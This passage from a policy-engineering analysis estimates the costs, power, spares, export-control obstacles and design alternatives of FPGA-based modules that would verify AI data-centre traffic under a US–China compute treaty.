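Cankaya cites an Epoch AI estimate that a data centre with 200,000 accelerators cost about $9.3 billion, so one with 100,000 would cost roughly $4.65 billion. The chips and transceivers for all eight modules come to 0.003% of that. Even if the total is tripled to allow for circuit boards, memory, power supplies and sealed cases, it stays below 0.01%.

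Cankaya expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on verification costing less than 10% of the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. Even if traffic were a hundred times the estimate, the modules would meet the stricter target, with parts costing $14 million, or 0.3% of the cost of the data centre. Cankaya's own estimate for a hundredfold increase in traffic is $885,000 for a site with 200,000 accelerators, but it assumes one FPGA for every 400 Gb/s, with no second chip and no spare modules.

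The modules would also need little power or space. If each FPGA and its fans drew 100 watts, the eight modules would use 2.4 kilowatts, while 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators can draw 70 megawatts. Even if each module were as tall as two ordinary servers, all eight would fit in half a rack. Cooling is harder because vents would give an intruder a way into the sealed box, so the case itself should carry the heat to fins on the outside.

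Other parts of the scheme cost far more than the FPGAs. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that the host might have to store up to 1,260 petabytes of traffic a year, which would require about €22.5 million worth of hard drives. Guards also cost more than the modules. Staffing one post around the clock takes 8,760 hours a year, which costs $438,000 at $50 an hour.

An outage would be even more expensive. Cankaya estimates that a unit of 256 accelerators can earn $100,000 a day from serving customers. For 100,000 accelerators, that is $39 million a day, so an hour offline would cost $1.6 million, more than ten times the price of the FPGAs and transceivers in all eight modules. The four spare modules cost $70,800, which is a small price for protection against an outage.

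### Engineering and spares

Cankaya and colleagues expect a small team to take a few months to demonstrate their single-chip gateway device, and they expect the parts to cost less than the team's time. The work a second chip adds depends on how much of the design process the engineers have to repeat.

*LiHA* shows what that process involves. The engineers generated test packets in software, calculated the correct results separately, and checked the simulated circuit against them. They then used AMD's toolchain for synthesis, placement and routing, timing fixes, power analysis and the final bitstream. They also built probes into the circuit to watch its internal signals while real traffic passed through.

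The same test packets and correct results would work for both chips. The All About Circuits core is also independent of any vendor, so engineers would not have to write the hash circuit twice, but they would have to repeat almost everything after simulation in the Chinese toolchain. Fixing the timing is likely to take longest. Every signal has to cross its part of the chip within one clock cycle, and a change that helps on one chip may do nothing on the other.

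Five engineers at $25,000 a month each would cost $500,000 if they built the first version in four months. Repeating half of that work for the second chip would add $250,000. These are rough assumptions, but the design is a one-time cost that the parties can spread over every site.

Security review would probably cost more. Each government has to check every bitstream, so a second chip would raise the number of reviews from two to four. If a review took ten specialists a year at $300,000 each, the second chip would add $6 million. The specialists may be harder to find than the money, especially for the Chinese bitstream. Every change to the logic would need new bitstreams and reviews, and a second, independently written circuit would add more work.

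The cost per site falls as the fleet grows. Cankaya cites an Epoch AI estimate that the world has AI chips equivalent to about 15 million H100s. Monitoring them all at the same ratio would take 1,200 modules, with 1,200 American and 2,400 Chinese FPGAs in total. The chips and transceivers for these modules would cost about $21 million. The extra design and review work would add about $42,000 per 100,000 accelerators.

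The parties also need spares. If 1% of the FPGAs failed each year, the fleet would lose 36. Nobody should repair a module that has handled the host's secrets, so the parties would have to destroy a whole module for each failed chip, or 36 modules a year, worth about $640,000. If half the fleet were in each country and every module contained only the monitor's chips, the parties would lose 18 modules a year, worth about $175,000. Over ten years, failures would use up 360 two-vendor modules, in addition to any that the laboratories dismantled.

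### The internal network

Accelerators in a data centre exchange far more data with each other and with storage than they send outside. A monitor might want to tap this internal traffic too, since a host could run a forbidden workload and export only a very short result.

Cankaya allows for 3 Tb/s of storage traffic for each unit of 256 accelerators, and each unit costs about $12 million. Three to six American FPGAs could handle that traffic, and with the optical parts a single-vendor tap would cost 0.3% to 0.5% of the unit's price. A Pango chip can receive only about 160 Gb/s over its 16 transceivers, so handling the same traffic would take 19 Chinese chips, at a total of $95,000. With those chips and a second set of optical receivers, the tap would cost roughly 1.3% to 1.5% of the unit's price, which is over the stricter target but well under 10%.

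Supply would be a bigger problem. The world has the equivalent of about 58,600 such units, which would need 1.1 million Chinese FPGAs for storage traffic alone. Cankaya guesses that the world makes only a few million mid-range and high-end FPGAs a year, but notes that no public figures exist. At that scale, custom chips for each side might be the only practical choice, and they would take longer to build.

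The network connecting the accelerators carries even more, up to about 205 Tb/s per unit. Cankaya proposes an optical switch that picks one of 256 fibres at random, so a single FPGA checks about 0.01% of the traffic. One more FPGA per unit would cost only 0.04%. But each fibre carries 400 Gb/s, much too fast for the Chinese chips' transceivers, and both chips would depend on the same switch to choose the sample.

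Diverting light is also riskier there. Cankaya warns that a splitter diverting even a tenth of the light would measurably raise failure rates across a large network, because some links have little signal to spare. Connections within a rack are often copper, which an optical splitter cannot copy. For now, the pairing suits only external links.

### Export and procurement rules

Moving an American FPGA to China may require a licence. As of 2025, American export rules controlled FPGAs whose transceivers could together carry 500 Gb/s or more in one direction. The KU15P's 32 fastest transceivers can together carry more than 1,000 Gb/s, well over the limit. The example module must receive only about 206 Gb/s, counting both directions, so engineers could choose a smaller American chip. Even a chip below the limit can need a licence if the buyer is a military body or on a list of restricted companies.

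The rules also cover technical information, so an American engineer who helps a Chinese colleague debug the board may be exporting technology even if no chip crosses the border. Published information is generally exempt, which is a practical reason to publish the hardware description. Cankaya and colleagues already assume a fully open design for their gateway device.

The Chinese vendor Fudan Microelectronics is under strict American licensing rules, so American engineers would struggle to work with it. Pango, another Chinese vendor, is the largest FPGA supplier to Huawei, according to the Atlantic Council, and Huawei has faced American export restrictions since 2019. Washington could restrict Pango as well while the module was still in development.

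The Commerce Department can block deals for communications equipment from countries it considers adversaries, and a Chinese board attached to an American AI data centre's main link is an obvious candidate. From December 2027, American law will also stop federal agencies from buying electronics that contain chips from SMIC, China's largest chip foundry. If SMIC made the Chinese FPGA, the American government might be unable to buy its own treaty module. China could avoid this purchasing problem by keeping ownership of the board and treating it as inspection equipment.

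China also restricts foreign chips. In 2023 its internet regulator told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying products from the American memory maker Micron, and in 2025 the government told state-funded data centres to stop using foreign AI chips. Neither order covers a small monitoring FPGA, but a similar order could. China could also refuse to export its own FPGAs. The Atlantic Council considers them a tempting target for an export ban, because the market is small enough for China to bear the loss and the chips matter a great deal to the United States.

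Under ordinary licensing, either government could delay a spare part whenever the two quarrelled. The treaty should therefore exempt a list of named chips, boards and spares from both countries' rules and let technicians discuss the design freely. New START set a precedent for writing equipment into a treaty by specifying what inspectors could bring on visits to American and Russian nuclear bases. Shipping each country's spares before the treaty took effect would also keep a later ban from stopping repairs.

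### Cheaper designs with one chip

A module could contain only the monitor's chip, with the host recomputing every hash from its own copy of the traffic, as in the Secure Gateway Device. In the American data centre this would remove the American FPGA and save $6,350 per module, or $50,800 for eight. In a Chinese data centre it would remove the two Chinese FPGAs and save $90,800.

The host would have to pay for the recomputation. An ordinary processor core can hash about 3 Gb/s with SHA-3, so 400 Gb/s would occupy about 130 cores, or one or two servers. This expense would make the small saving from using one chip even smaller, and the host would lose the gate's protection against leaks. The one-chip design would still face the legal obstacles, because the monitor's chip would come from abroad.

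The other way to use a single chip is to select modules at random and inspect them destructively. If the fleet of 1,200 modules were divided evenly between the two countries, removing the second vendor's chips would save about $10.6 million, while building 60 extra one-chip modules for the laboratories would cost about $530,000. Random inspection would therefore be cheaper only if examining each module cost less than about $168,000. Dismantling a modern FPGA could easily cost more than that, and random inspection would still be weak against product-wide trojans.

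The best argument for starting with one chip is speed, because the second toolchain, the extra reviews and the faster Chinese transceivers could all delay the module. The parties could design the case with room for both boards, install the monitor's board first, and let the host recompute the hashes. They could add the second board and the comparator once those were ready. Until then, the host should keep its most valuable secrets, such as encryption keys, off the monitored links.
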